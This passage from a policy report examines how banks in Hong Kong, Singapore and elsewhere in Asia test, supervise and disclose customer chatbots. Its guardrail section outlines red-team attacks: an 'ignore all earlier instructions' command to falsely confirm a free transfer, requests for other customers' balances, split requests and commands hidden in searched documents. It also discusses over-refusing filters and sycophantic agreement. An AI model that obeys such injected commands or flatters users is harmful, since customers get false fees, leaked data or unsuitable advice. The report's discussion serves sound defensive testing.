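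Employees then write the correct answers from the fee schedule. Suppose the schedule lists a $25 charge for a transfer to Australia, with a warning that the receiving bank may deduct its own fee. A reply that gives the amount without the warning is a hallucination by the HKMA's definition. Markers should therefore check the amount, currency, account type and warning separately.

When an answer fails, the team can look at the passages the search program gave the model. If the right page was missing, the team needs to fix the search or the index. If the page was there but the model left out the warning, better instructions or a different model may help. The passages can help the team find the cause of an error, but the team should not mark answers against them, because a chatbot that accurately repeats last year's fee schedule still gives the customer the wrong fee.

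Marking thousands of answers by hand takes a long time, so many developers have a second language model compare each answer with the approved one and report any difference. This works reasonably well for wrong amounts but less well for missing conditions, especially if both models tend to overlook the same things. The bank can check the second model by having employees mark a random sample of the same answers. If the second model misses one error in five, the bank has to account for that when it estimates the chatbot's error rate.

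### Changing the wording and the language

A chatbot that correctly answers "What is the fee for a transfer to Australia?" may fail on "TT to Aus how much" (TT is short for telegraphic transfer). It may also fail when a customer asks how much a daughter in Perth will receive from a $5,000 payment, because that answer depends on the exchange rate and the receiving bank's deduction as well as the fee. Testers should ask each important question in several ways. They should also repeat some questions word for word, because the software picks its words partly at random. The SFC asks brokers to check how well their high-risk language models handle changes in wording, and the same reasoning applies to questions about fees.

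Language can cause larger differences. Most models are trained on much more English than Tamil or written Cantonese. Translating the English test questions is an easy way to start, but the translations are often unlike anything a customer would type. A Hong Kong customer might use the colloquial 過數 for a transfer, while the bank's documents use 轉賬. Customers in Singapore mix English with Mandarin or Malay in one sentence.

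Numbers need their own test. Chinese counts large sums in units of 10,000, so a model that misreads 10萬 (100,000) as 10,000 may quote the fee for a smaller transfer. An Indian bank would have the same problem with lakhs (units of 100,000).

Supervisors have said little about testing each language separately. But a bank could hardly call its tests proportionate if it tested only in English and half its customers wrote in Chinese. Good results in one language are weak evidence about another, so the bank needs a separate set of test questions for each language it offers. If it can't find people to write the questions and mark the answers in a language, it should send customers who use that language to staff who speak it.

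### Testing the guardrails

Guardrails are controls around a model that block, filter or redirect unsuitable inputs or outputs. One program may check the customer's message before the model receives it, and another may check the reply before the customer sees it. Standing instructions to the model are a weaker control because the model doesn't always follow them.

Red teamers try to defeat these controls. They might type a command to ignore all earlier instructions and confirm that the transfer is free, ask for another customer's balance, or spread a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. They can also hide a command in a document that the chatbot will search. Waystone's *Consultation* (2026), a compliance firm's summary of the MAS draft, lists inaccurate, harmful or inappropriate chatbot replies among the risks and warns that they lead to complaints and damage a firm's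 reputation. The committee that advised India's central bank recommended red teaming throughout an AI system's life, with more frequent exercises for riskier systems.

No set of test attacks can cover everything that customers or criminals will think of, so it is safer to limit what the chatbot can access. If the fee chatbot has no connection to customers' accounts, it can't reveal a balance however someone asks. A bank that later adds the connection should repeat all the testing.

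Guardrails can also block too much. A filter designed to catch distressing messages could stop a customer who asks how to close a dead parent's account. Under China's technical requirements for public generative AI services, a provider's testers should confirm that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These limits concern illegal or sensitive content, not banking, but measuring both missed and mistaken refusals is useful there too. If a chatbot that answers questions about fees received 50,000 a month and wrongly refused 5% of them, 2,500 would go unanswered, though most of those customers could telephone instead.

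### How many questions are enough

Even if the chatbot correctly answers all 300 questions the team puts to it, its true error rate could still be high enough to matter.

If a chatbot gets a share *p* of questions wrong and its errors are independent, its chance of answering *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 questions, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A chatbot with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound on the error rate when testers find no errors. For any number of tests without an error, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

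The bank needs about 3,000 tests without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. That would mean at most 50 wrong answers in 50,000 chats, instead of 500. If testers find errors, the upper bound on the rate rises.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 300 tests | Wrong answers in 50,000 chats at that rate | Upper bound after 3,000 tests | Wrong answers in 50,000 chats at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
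| 0 | 1.0% | 500 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 800 | 0.16% | 80 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1,050 | 0.21% | 105 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1,300 | 0.26% | 130 |

These figures depend on the tests being independent. Rewording questions helps find weaknesses, but it may add little to the effective sample size. If the team writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests. But if the chatbot tends to get all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong, the tests provide closer to 100 tests' worth of evidence, and the upper bound is nearer 3% than 0.1%.

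The questions must also be representative, with roughly the same mix of topics as customers' questions. Rare topics will then get few questions. If one question in 100 concerns the penalty for breaking a fixed deposit, a representative set of 300 contains about three of them. Three correct answers out of three are consistent with an error rate as high as 63% on that topic. The bank therefore needs a separate, larger set for any topic where mistakes have serious consequences, and should report its results separately.

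Testers who overlook errors weaken the evidence further. If they notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 tests gives an upper bound of about 1.25% on the error rate.

A bank that requires zero mistakes in 3,000 tests will often reject an acceptable chatbot. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would make at least one mistake in nearly four out of five such trials. The bank could instead plan a larger test that allows for one mistake. About 4,750 tests with one error are enough to show a rate below 0.1%.

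An employee who spends two minutes on each answer needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to mark 3,000 answers. A large bank can easily spare the time, even for several languages. Smaller banks will find it harder, and they may also lack people who know how to design the tests. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that the industry had welcomed the HKMA's latest paper on AI but that smaller banks could struggle to govern their models.

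### Whether supervisors should set an error limit

No financial supervisor in Asia appears to have set a maximum error rate for customer chatbots. The closest figure is the 90% pass mark in China's technical requirements. A chatbot held to that mark could give wrong answers about transfer fees in 5,000 of 50,000 chats and still pass.

A published limit on error rates would help customers, inspectors and small firms. At present one bank may accept an error rate of 1% and another 0.01%, and customers cannot tell which limit applies to the chatbot they are using. An inspector who thinks a bank's limit is too loose has to argue from general principles. With a published limit, small firms could spend their time meeting it instead of working out what it should be.

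A single error-rate target would have to cover very different mistakes. An error rate of 0.5% is tolerable for questions about branch opening hours but much too high for questions about paying off a mortgage early. Supervisors would also have to decide whether a missing warning counts as a full error. A bank could reach the target by filling its test with easy questions or making the chatbot refuse hard ones, and might then stop looking for mistakes.

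The arguments against a single error limit for every chatbot are stronger than those for it, but they don't justify leaving the limit entirely to each bank. Supervisors could ask banks to set a limit for each topic, explain it, and record how many questions they tested, how they chose them and how many errors they found. MAS could do this without abandoning its proportionate approach. Inspectors could then quickly see if a bank had released a chatbot after testing it on only 20 questions, and banks with similar services would have to explain very different limits.

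### Validation by people who did not build it

The team that builds a chatbot is badly placed to judge it. Developers run test questions and revise the instructions until the answers are right. After a few weeks, the chatbot does well on those questions, partly because the team has fitted the instructions to them.

Banks in MAS's 2024 review required independent validation or review before releasing higher-risk AI, while most had colleagues review lower-risk AI. The HKMA's 2019 principles also favour involving someone independent of the developers. For a chatbot that only answers questions about transfer fees, a reviewer from another team may be enough. If the bank extends the chatbot to mortgages, the case for using a specialist validation department becomes much stronger.

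The validator should write new questions and keep them from the developers. If the chatbot fails some, the developers can use the failures to improve it, but the validator then needs new questions for the next round. Reusing the old ones would show only that the developers had fixed the mistakes they already knew about. The validator should also check the approved answers, because an error in one would make the chatbot's score on that question meaningless.

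Because MAS is interested in replicable records, the bank should keep the question, the answer, the passages retrieved, the standing instructions and the model version for each test. A second run may still produce different wording, so the validator can repeat the test several times and compare the error rates.

### A limited release and live monitoring

Customers behave differently with a chatbot than on the telephone, so testing with past calls won't find every problem. The bank can release the chatbot first to its own employees and then to a small share of customers. The HKMA said in 2024 that banks should keep a person in control during the early stage of customer-facing generative AI, and a small release makes that much easier.

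If the bank sends 2% of the expected 50,000 monthly chats to the chatbot, staff can read all 1,000 conversations from the first month. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%. This is better evidence than a laboratory test of the same size because the questions came from real customers. Three such months would provide the 3,000 tests needed for a bound of 0.1%, provided that the chatbot had not changed and the first customers were typical of the rest. Volunteers are often younger and more used to such software, so the bank would do better to choose customers at random.

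Once the chatbot is open to everyone, staff can check a random sample of conversations. If they read 300 a week, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of conversations contain one, but only about a 26% chance when 0.1% do. A week with no errors found therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot is still within a limit of one in 1,000. The bank has to combine about ten weeks of results to have a 95% chance of finding an error at that lower rate.

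Unlike outside testers, a bank also has records of what it charged for each transfer, which it can compare with any fee the chatbot quoted the customer beforehand. This finds errors that customers never noticed, though it misses cases where the chatbot quoted too high a fee and the customer decided against the transfer. Complaints are worth reading for the same reason as test failures, but their number is a poor measure of the error rate because people complain only about mistakes they notice.

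Sanganeria notes that MAS's draft included monitoring among its controls for generative AI. Banks in the 2024 review chose performance measures and tracked them after release. To be useful, each measure needs a limit and an agreed response. For example, a bank might investigate if the error rate on transfer fees passes 0.1%, and replace the model's answers on that topic with the published fee page if it passes 0.5%. A sudden rise in refusals, or in customers who ask for a person after one reply, can indicate a problem before anyone has checked the answers. Few Indian firms using AI were checking for drift in 2025, so many lenders there would have to build this monitoring from scratch.

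### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and documents that was tested, so when the supplier replaces the model, the bank has to gather much of its evidence again. MAS listed change management alongside monitoring in its 2025 proposal.

The most efficient check is to put the same questions to the old and new models and compare the answers one by one. Suppose each model makes three errors in 3,000 tests, but the old model's errors all concern replacement cards, while the new model gives the wrong penalty for withdrawing a fixed deposit early. Comparing only the error rates would miss a change that could cost one customer thousands of dollars. The team should therefore review every question that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong.

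The bank also needs to repeat the guardrail tests when the model changes. A new model may be more accurate on fees but easier to manipulate into ignoring its instructions, or more likely to refuse ordinary questions. After these tests, the bank can give the new version to a small share of customers and keep the old one ready in case something goes wrong. To do this, it needs a contract that lets it use both versions for a while.

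The bank can automatically ask the chatbot 50 important questions every morning to catch changes that the supplier doesn't announce. A test this short cannot establish that the error rate is low, but it would reveal a large change within a day.

The bank's own changes need checking too. When a new fee schedule takes effect on 1 January, staff must update the index and the approved answers at the same time, and check that the old fees no longer appear. A new greeting doesn't need all 3,000 tests, so the bank needs a rule for which changes require a short test, which require the full set, and who decides. Testing in proportion to risk, taken literally, should cover this, since the risk of a change depends on how it could affect customers, not on how many words someone edited.

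### Results from Hong Kong's sandbox

The HKMA has gone further than most supervisors in letting banks test these methods under supervision. Its sandbox with Cyberport has admitted firms in three rounds.

| Round | Participants | Uses of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 10 banks and 4 technology partners | 15 | Began in early 2025, ended on 31 October 2025 |
| Second cohort | 20 banks and 14 technology partners | 27 | Announced on 15 October 2025 |
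| Sandbox++ | 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners | 36 | Participants announced in August 2026 |

Banks in the first cohort worked on risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience. They tried several ways of adapting models, including fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples from the bank's own work. They also identified and tested practical ways to reduce hallucination, according to the HKMA's report on the cohort (2025). When the HKMA presented the report at a symposium, it said the technical lessons from the trials included how to put guardrails in place.

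The measured results were encouraging but are weak evidence of accuracy. Users rated 86% of the outputs favourably and considered more than 70% of the AI-written credit assessments valuable as a reference, according to an account on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The fine-tuned models could also process every case narrative, whereas staff had previously looked at samples.

A favourable rating doesn't mean the answer was correct. A user who didn't check a clear, polite reply would probably be pleased with it even if it gave the wrong fee, and might not be pleased with a correct reply that they found long-winded. The ratings also can't be turned into an error rate for a public chatbot, because the participants were testing many different tools under close supervision. The figure for credit assessments is the more sobering of the two, because up to three in ten were not considered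 valuable even for an officer to consult. According to the account, hallucinations and factual errors still needed controls, and models should be retrained periodically on fresh data to keep up with new products and market conditions.

On the day the first cohort ended, the HKMA sent the report to banks with a letter from Carmen Chu, its executive director for banking supervision. The report gives guidance on preparing data, fine-tuning, evaluating outputs and monitoring models. Chu wrote, "We encourage all Authorized Institutions to review this paper" (HKMA, 2025), which is much softer than the language of a circular. A bank that uses another method does not breach any requirement, but it would be wise to be familiar with the report before an HKMA examiner asks how it evaluates its chatbot.

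The second cohort came from more than 60 proposals, and the HKMA saw in it a shift from experimenting with AI to making it secure and reliable. One aim was to investigate what the HKMA calls "A.I. vs A.I.", the use of AI to manage the risks of AI, such as having one model grade another's answers. The Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation* describes a new series of workshops, the Sandbox Collaboratory, that brings banks and technology providers together early on. This could be particularly useful to banks that have identified a problem but lack the engineers to solve it.

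A later report would be most useful on customer chatbots if it said how many questions each bank tested, how it chose them, and how many answers were wrong in each language, because more participants alone will not produce better evidence. Banks may not want to publish their error rates, but the HKMA could combine the results without naming them.

### A shared way to assess reliability

The HKMA is also developing a toolkit with the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. It is meant to help banks and supervisors judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable, the Hong Kong China News Agency reported on 4 September 2026. The toolkit, called Project Noor, will also cover explainability (how well people can understand why a model produced a given output), according to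 李.

The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said banks' next challenge was to expand their use of AI in a way that customers and supervisors would trust. The partners planned to test a prototype of the toolkit in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped to launch it in early 2027.

A common method of measuring errors could help the HKMA tell whether one bank's chatbot was more accurate than another's or had just been asked easier questions. Small banks would gain most, since they could use a method that supervisors had helped to design. But a general toolkit wouldn't include details such as what a particular bank charges for a transfer to Australia, so each bank would still have to supply its own questions and correct answers. It would also have to reassess the chatbot whenever the supplier replaced the model.

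## Customer chatbots: human review, disclosure and access to a person

Even a well-tested chatbot will give some customers wrong answers, so supervisors ask banks not only to test it but also to have people check its output, to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, and to let them reach an employee. The HKMA's four-page circular of 19 August 2024 covers all of this and is one of the most specific statements in Asia about customer chatbots.

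### Hong Kong's circular of August 2024

The HKMA told banks to apply its 2019 consumer protection principles in proportion to the risk. It also added expectations under the same four headings because it thought hallucination and the difficulty of explaining a complex model's output could affect customers more seriously.

Under the first heading, governance and accountability, the HKMA holds the board and senior management accountable and expects them to use an appropriate committee to consider how an application could affect customers. They should make sure that the bank limits what the application is for, has policies on responsible use and validates the model. Validation includes the human-in-the-loop requirement. A person should keep control of the decision-making process, particularly during the early stage of deployment, so that the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading.

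On fairness, the HKMA expects objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes. It suggests anonymising some kinds of data, using datasets that represent the population fairly and correcting bias during validation. Consistency is probably the hardest of these outcomes to achieve with a chatbot that answers questions about fees, since two customers who ask the same question can get different replies. Uneven accuracy across languages would also be a fairness problem.

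The opt-out also comes under fairness. The circular is less strict than Shen's report, which said banks should ensure customers can opt out of the technology. During the early stage of deployment, banks should, "as far as practicable", let customers opt out of generative AI or ask a person to intervene in a decision it has generated. A bank that cannot offer this should provide a channel through which customers can ask for a review. The HKMA will also accept other measures that have the same effect.

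A review channel protects customers less well than an opt-out, because customers have to doubt an answer before they will ask for a review. Someone who reads that a transfer costs $5 has no reason to ask for one until the bank charges $25. It is also debatable whether quoting a fee counts as a "decision", though refusing to refund the difference would.

Under transparency and disclosure, banks should tell customers that they use generative AI, what they use it for and what its limitations are. The 2019 principles add that customers should learn this before the service begins.

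Under the last heading, data privacy and protection, banks must comply with Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. They should also consider the privacy commissioner's 2021 document on ethical AI and 2024 document on protecting personal data when using AI. Privacy matters even for simple questions, because a customer who asks about a fee may type an account number or mention a divorce.

The HKMA also encouraged banks to use generative AI to protect customers, for example by identifying those who are vulnerable or need a clearer explanation of a product's terms. A chatbot that answers questions about fees could do this in a small way by offering to connect customers with an employee if they ask the same question three times.

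The circular appears to remain in force unchanged. In April 2026, the HKMA's register listed the circular's annex as current, under the original date. The ART framework of October 2026 supplements the circular. According to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, HKMA deputy chief executive Arthur Yuen named effective human oversight as one of the things that would let banks benefit from AI while keeping customers' trust. The article does not mention any change to the circular.

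The HKMA did not define the "early stage", on which both the human-in-the-loop requirement and the opt-out depend. It could mean the industry's early stage, since the HKMA used similar words about the whole banking sector in 2024. The more natural reading is that each bank has its own, so a bank that launches its first chatbot in 2027 would be in its early stage even if its competitors were not. It would be sensible for a bank to end the stage on evidence, such as three consecutive months with an error rate below its limit, and to return to it when the supplier replaces the model.

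### Why employees cannot approve every answer

Human review is harder for chatbot replies than for internal documents because customers expect an answer in seconds. By contrast, a credit officer can spend 20 minutes comparing a loan summary with the original bank statements.

Checking 50,000 replies a month at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, the working time of ten or eleven people. The bank would need more staff than that because customers also write at night and in bursts on payday. More fundamentally, an employee has to look up the fee to check it, and could then type the answer without the chatbot.

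A bank can realistically have staff approve every reply during a small release, when 1,000 replies a month take about 33 hours to review. At larger volumes, it has to read the HKMA's wording more loosely, so that a person "retains control" by deciding what the chatbot may say, watching conversations and stepping in. But the control is meant to ensure that outputs are accurate, so a manager who can switch the chatbot off but never reads its answers would hardly satisfy it.

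Banks have several alternatives.

| Method | When the check takes place | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each reply | Before the customer sees it | The employee misses the mistake |
| Approved answers only | When staff write the answers | The model picks the wrong answer, or the answer is out of date |
| Handover on low confidence | Before the customer sees it, for doubtful replies | The model is confident and wrong |
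| Sampling after the event | Days or weeks later | The first customers act on the mistake |
| Limits on topics | Before launch | Mistakes on the topics that remain |

With approved answers, the model only identifies the customer's question and selects a text that staff have already written. It can't invent a fee, though it may select the wrong one, such as the fee for business accounts. A less rigid version lets the model write the sentence while ordinary software inserts the figure from the fee schedule. This works very well for transfer fees, but not for a customer deciding whether to break a fixed deposit, because no approved text covers that person's circumstances.

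To hand low-confidence replies to staff, the software needs a way to measure confidence. It can use the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply, or generate the reply five times and check whether the answers agree. Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 1% of its 50,000 replies wrong, and the least confident 10% of replies contain 60% of the mistakes. Staff who review that 10% read 5,000 replies and can catch up to 300 of the 500 mistakes, while 5,000 replies chosen at random would contain only about 50. Neither measure helps much when the search program has retrieved last year's fee schedule, because the model will repeat the old fee with high confidence.

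A second model can also check each reply before it goes out, quickly enough for a live chat. The HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) named "A.I. vs. A.I." quality assurance as a next step, though employees would still have to check the second model's work.

Reviewing a sample of chatbot answers protects later customers better than earlier ones. It does more good if the bank also searches its records for everyone who received the same wrong answer and gives them the right one. Topic limits, which send questions on some subjects straight to staff, are the crudest method but probably the most dependable.

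MAS left this choice to firms in its draft Guidelines. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, firms should maintain appropriate human oversight across the AI life cycle under the draft and review their controls regularly. ASIFMA accepted that high-impact client-facing AI should get stricter oversight, but argued that client contact should be only one factor in a tool's risk rating. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only quotes transfer fees from a table.

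### How well people catch a model's mistakes

The case for human review rests on the assumption that people notice errors. Recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

The closest comparison with a bank employee approving a chatbot's reply comes from medicine. In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors planted by the researchers. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

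Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bank can act on this finding by making it as quick for an employee to reject a reply as to approve it. Paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked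 it.

None of these people worked in a bank, and checking a fee against a table is easier than checking a diagnosis. But the researchers in the two medical studies planted errors in a fifth to a half of the items, while a decent fee chatbot might be wrong once in 100 replies. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the images, and 30% of the time when it was in one image in 100.

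If bank employees missed two thirds of errors, as the doctors did, reviewing all 50,000 replies before they were sent would stop about 170 of the 500 wrong ones. The bank would spend roughly ten hours of staff time on each mistake it caught. Inserting fees directly from the fee schedule would probably prevent more mistakes with much less work.

*Singapore*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists over-reliance on automated output among the concerns behind MAS's draft Guidelines. Sanganeria notes that the draft asked firms to allow for automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily) and decision fatigue. A bank could do so by giving reviewers short shifts and adding known errors to their queue. If a reviewer catches only six of 20 planted errors, the bank learns before a customer does that its human review is a weak safeguard.

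### Reaching a person

Customers who suspect a mistake can do some of the checking if an employee is available. Hong Kong's circular is unusual in calling for customers to be able to opt out of generative AI itself. Singapore's FEAT principles, which include channels for queries and appeals, resemble Hong Kong's fallback more than its opt-out.

An opt-out from generative AI achieves very little if the bank puts the option three menus deep, or connects the customer to an employee who copies replies from the same model. To honour the request, an employee who is asked about a fee, for example, should look it up in the fee schedule. The bank should also pass the earlier conversation to the employee, or customers will have to explain everything again and many will give up.

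The workload is manageable. If customers ask for a person in 5% of 50,000 monthly chats and each conversation takes ten minutes, the bank needs about 420 hours of staff time a month, a quarter of what it would need to approve every reply. Staff also spend those hours on customers who have some reason to want help.

Some customers cannot use the usual fallback, a telephone number. 卢 reports that HSBC has tested a tool in the HKMA's sandbox that uses generative AI to turn text into sign language for customers with hearing difficulties. Such a tool could widen access a good deal, but it would make human review harder because reviewers would need to know sign language to check its output.

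### What customers must be told, and when

The six jurisdictions in the table differ in what a bank has to disclose about a chatbot that answers questions about fees.

| Jurisdiction | What the customer should learn | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | That AI generated the text | In the reply or on the chat screen | Regulation, since 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | That the service uses generative AI, and that AI produced the output | In advance, and with the output | Statute, with fines on hold |
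| Hong Kong | The use, purpose and limitations of generative AI | Before the service begins | Circular |
| Singapore | What the chatbot can do, how reliable it is, how it handles data and how to report problems | At first use, and afterwards from within the chatbot | Voluntary guidelines |
| India | No binding duty specific to chatbots; the RBI's draft covers AI-driven financial decisions | Not settled | Consultation draft |
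| Indonesia | No binding duty specific to AI; OJK's guide for banks encourages transparency | Not specified | Guidance |

China's labelling measures, which the CAC issued with three other government bodies in March 2025, require two kinds of label. The visible label can be words or a symbol at the start, middle or end of the text, or a prominent notice on the chat screen. The hidden label goes into a file's metadata and records that AI generated the content, along with who provided it and a reference number. A notice above the chat box should therefore be enough when the chatbot answers an ordinary question about fees. If the customer can download the answer as a file, the file needs both labels. The measures aim to stop people from passing off synthetic content as real, so a correctly labelled reply may still contain the wrong fee.

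In South Korea, a bank can give the advance notice in its terms or on the screen. The enforcement decree waives the notice where the use of AI is obvious, for example from the service's name, so a bank that calls its chatbot "AI Assistant" may need to do very little to comply.

Singapore's approach is voluntary but would give users much more information. In July 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, covering chatbots that serve the public (Singapore Business Review, *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency*, 2026). The guidelines propose an "info card", similar to a medicine label, that answers four questions IMDA drew from interviews with local users: what the chatbot can and can't do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to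 report a problem.

The card should make at least one substantive statement on each question. "We take safety seriously" does not count. Users should see a safety statement and a link to the card before their first conversation, and should be able to reach the card from the chatbot afterwards. The fee chatbot's card might state that the chatbot can explain transfer charges but can't see the customer's account, that it sometimes leaves out other banks' deductions, and that the fee schedule has the definitive figures.

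IMDA lets firms describe in words how well their safeguards work, without publishing scores, and asks only for information about a supplier's model that is reasonably available to them. Both concessions make the card easier to produce, but customers still can't compare banks' error rates. A bank should update the card when it switches to a model that behaves very differently, but not for every minor upgrade.

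MAS, DBS, OCBC and Standard Chartered were among the organisations that gave IMDA feedback on the guidelines, so the banking industry knows what is in them. IMDA invited sector regulators to build on the guidelines. MAS could do so with little effort by telling banks that it will look for the card when it examines a customer chatbot.

In India, the disclosure duty in the RBI's draft would cover a loan refusal but probably not a quote for a transfer fee, so the final text could exclude the most common kind of bank chatbot. India's 2026 rules on synthetic media don't cover such a chatbot either, because they deal with realistic audio and images on online platforms.

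### Whether notices change what customers do

The best-known study of telling people that they are dealing with a machine is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019). It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a person or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as the company's proficient salespeople when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it said so at the start of the call.

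That is a very large effect, but the experiment predates modern language models, and people have since become far more used to talking to AI. It also tested sales calls rather than questions that customers chose to ask. Still, the result shows why firms may prefer an inconspicuous notice, and why supervisors therefore have reason to specify where the notice goes.

Warnings about accuracy seem to do less. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks, and showed them a language model's advice after they had answered alone. Some saw a disclaimer, while others saw other aids, such as highlighting on words the model was unsure of. The aids made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. If a fee chatbot is right 99 times in 100, a customer who distrusts every reply equally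 will waste time on the 99 correct replies and gain little on the wrong one.

A warning attached to a particular answer looks more promising. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system began replies with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. A bank could use its confidence measure for handovers to decide when to show such a warning, and link to the fee schedule beside any doubtful figure. There seems to be no published trial of these warnings on a bank's generative chatbot, although any large bank could run one in a month by showing customers different wording and counting how many open the fee schedule.

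### A wrong fee in Hong Kong and in Singapore

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to send rent money to a daughter in Perth. The chatbot quotes a $5 fee and doesn't mention the receiving bank's fee, so the customer turns down a transfer company that charges $12. The bank then charges $25, the receiving bank deducts $15, and the rent arrives short.

Under the HKMA's circular, a bank in Hong Kong should have had a committee consider how wrong answers could affect customers, and had staff validate the model on this kind of question. It should also have told the customer that the chatbot used generative AI and had limitations. If the bank launched the chatbot two months ago, a person should also have been controlling its output, and the customer should have been able to opt out or, if that was not possible, ask for a review. If the chatbot has run well for three years, the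 bank has a stronger case that sampling was enough. Blaming the software will not help in either case, given what the HKMA's head of enforcement said at the forum covered by The Standard.

In Singapore, MAS's AI Guidelines have not yet taken effect in December 2026, and IMDA's info card is voluntary. The bank still has older obligations. Under MAS's fair dealing guidelines, revised in 2024, customers should receive clear, relevant and timely information. The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act treats a false claim to a consumer as an unfair practice, whether a person or a machine makes it. Both apply to the wrong answer itself, not to how the bank supervised the chatbot.

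From October 2027, MAS can also ask who was responsible for the chatbot and how the bank rated its risk. A year later, it can also ask about testing, human oversight and monitoring. But MAS lets the bank decide how much human review the chatbot's answers about fees need, so a bank that checked only a sample of replies from the first day could defend that choice more easily in Singapore than in Hong Kong.

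A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the bank in Hong Kong or Singapore. The HKMA expects both disclosure and accurate output, and IMDA states that its guidelines do not affect other legal obligations. Refunding this customer might settle the complaint, but either supervisor could reasonably ask how many others received the same answer, and the bank can answer only if it kept the conversations.

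## Investment and insurance advice

Supervisors regulate investment advice more strictly than answers about fees because a recommendation to buy the wrong fund is much harder to put right than a misquoted transfer fee. Nobody can be sure what the customer would have bought instead. But a chatbot can start giving investment advice even if nobody at the bank planned for it to.

### Where information ends and advice begins

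Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance defines advising on securities as giving advice on whether to buy or sell securities, which ones, when, or on what terms, or issuing analyses or reports that help people make those decisions. A firm needs a licence or registration to do this as a business, whether a person or a program writes the advice or reports.

Singapore's Financial Advisers Act similarly covers advice on investment products in any form, including electronic. A&O Shearman's *Regulatory Developments Affecting Financial Advisers* describes MAS's guidelines of 10 July 2019 on how it decides whether someone is giving financial advice. Broadly, a factual description of a product is information, while an opinion or recommendation about it is advice.

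Suppose a bank intends its fund assistant to give information but not advice. A customer asks what a high-yield bond fund holds and what it charges, and the assistant answers from the fund's factsheet. The customer then asks which of the bank's bond funds paid the most last year. The answer is a fact, but naming one fund begins to look like a suggestion. Finally, the customer says they are retired and will need the money next year, and asks whether the fund would be a good choice. If the assistant replies that it "could suit someone looking for steady income", it has given advice, and the advice is bad for someone who needs the money so soon.

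A chatbot's replies can shift from general information to personal advice during a conversation without the software detecting the change. Developers train language models to be helpful, and people usually find a direct answer more helpful than a refusal. The model also bases each reply on the whole conversation, so it may tailor an answer to the customer's age and plans even if the customer asked a general question. Instructing the model never to give advice reduces the problem, but the model may stop following that instruction after 20 messages.

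A chatbot can also give advice by agreeing with a customer. If a customer says they plan to put everything into one fund and the chatbot calls the plan sensible, it has given an opinion on whether to buy. The SFC's November 2024 circular classifies this tendency to echo users' opinions, right or wrong, as a form of hallucination.

A recommendation is still a recommendation even if it is labelled "for information only". MAS has applied similar reasoning to people who discuss investments on social media. It helped to produce a guide on when online content creators may need a licence, and sent advisory letters to five creators, according to RegTech Analyst's *MAS issues digital guidelines to protect investors*.

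The bank can make accidental advice less likely by having the chatbot list funds alphabetically, with the same facts about each. It can also use a separate program to detect when a customer has both described their circumstances and asked for an opinion, and to pass the conversation to a licensed adviser. Testers need to write whole conversations that move gradually toward a request for advice, because a chatbot that refuses to answer "Which fund should I buy?" as the first question may answer it as the twelfth.

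### What an adviser has to know about the customer

Once a firm gives advice, it has a duty of suitability. In Hong Kong, the SFC's Code of Conduct requires a firm that recommends a product to make sure the recommendation is reasonable in light of what it knows, or should know, about the client. Since 2017 firms have also had to write this duty into their client agreements, so a client can sue for breach of contract.

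In Singapore, a MAS notice lists what an adviser should find out before recommending an investment, including the client's objectives, risk tolerance, financial situation and existing investments. A client who loses money by relying on a recommendation that had no reasonable basis can claim damages under the Financial Advisers Act.

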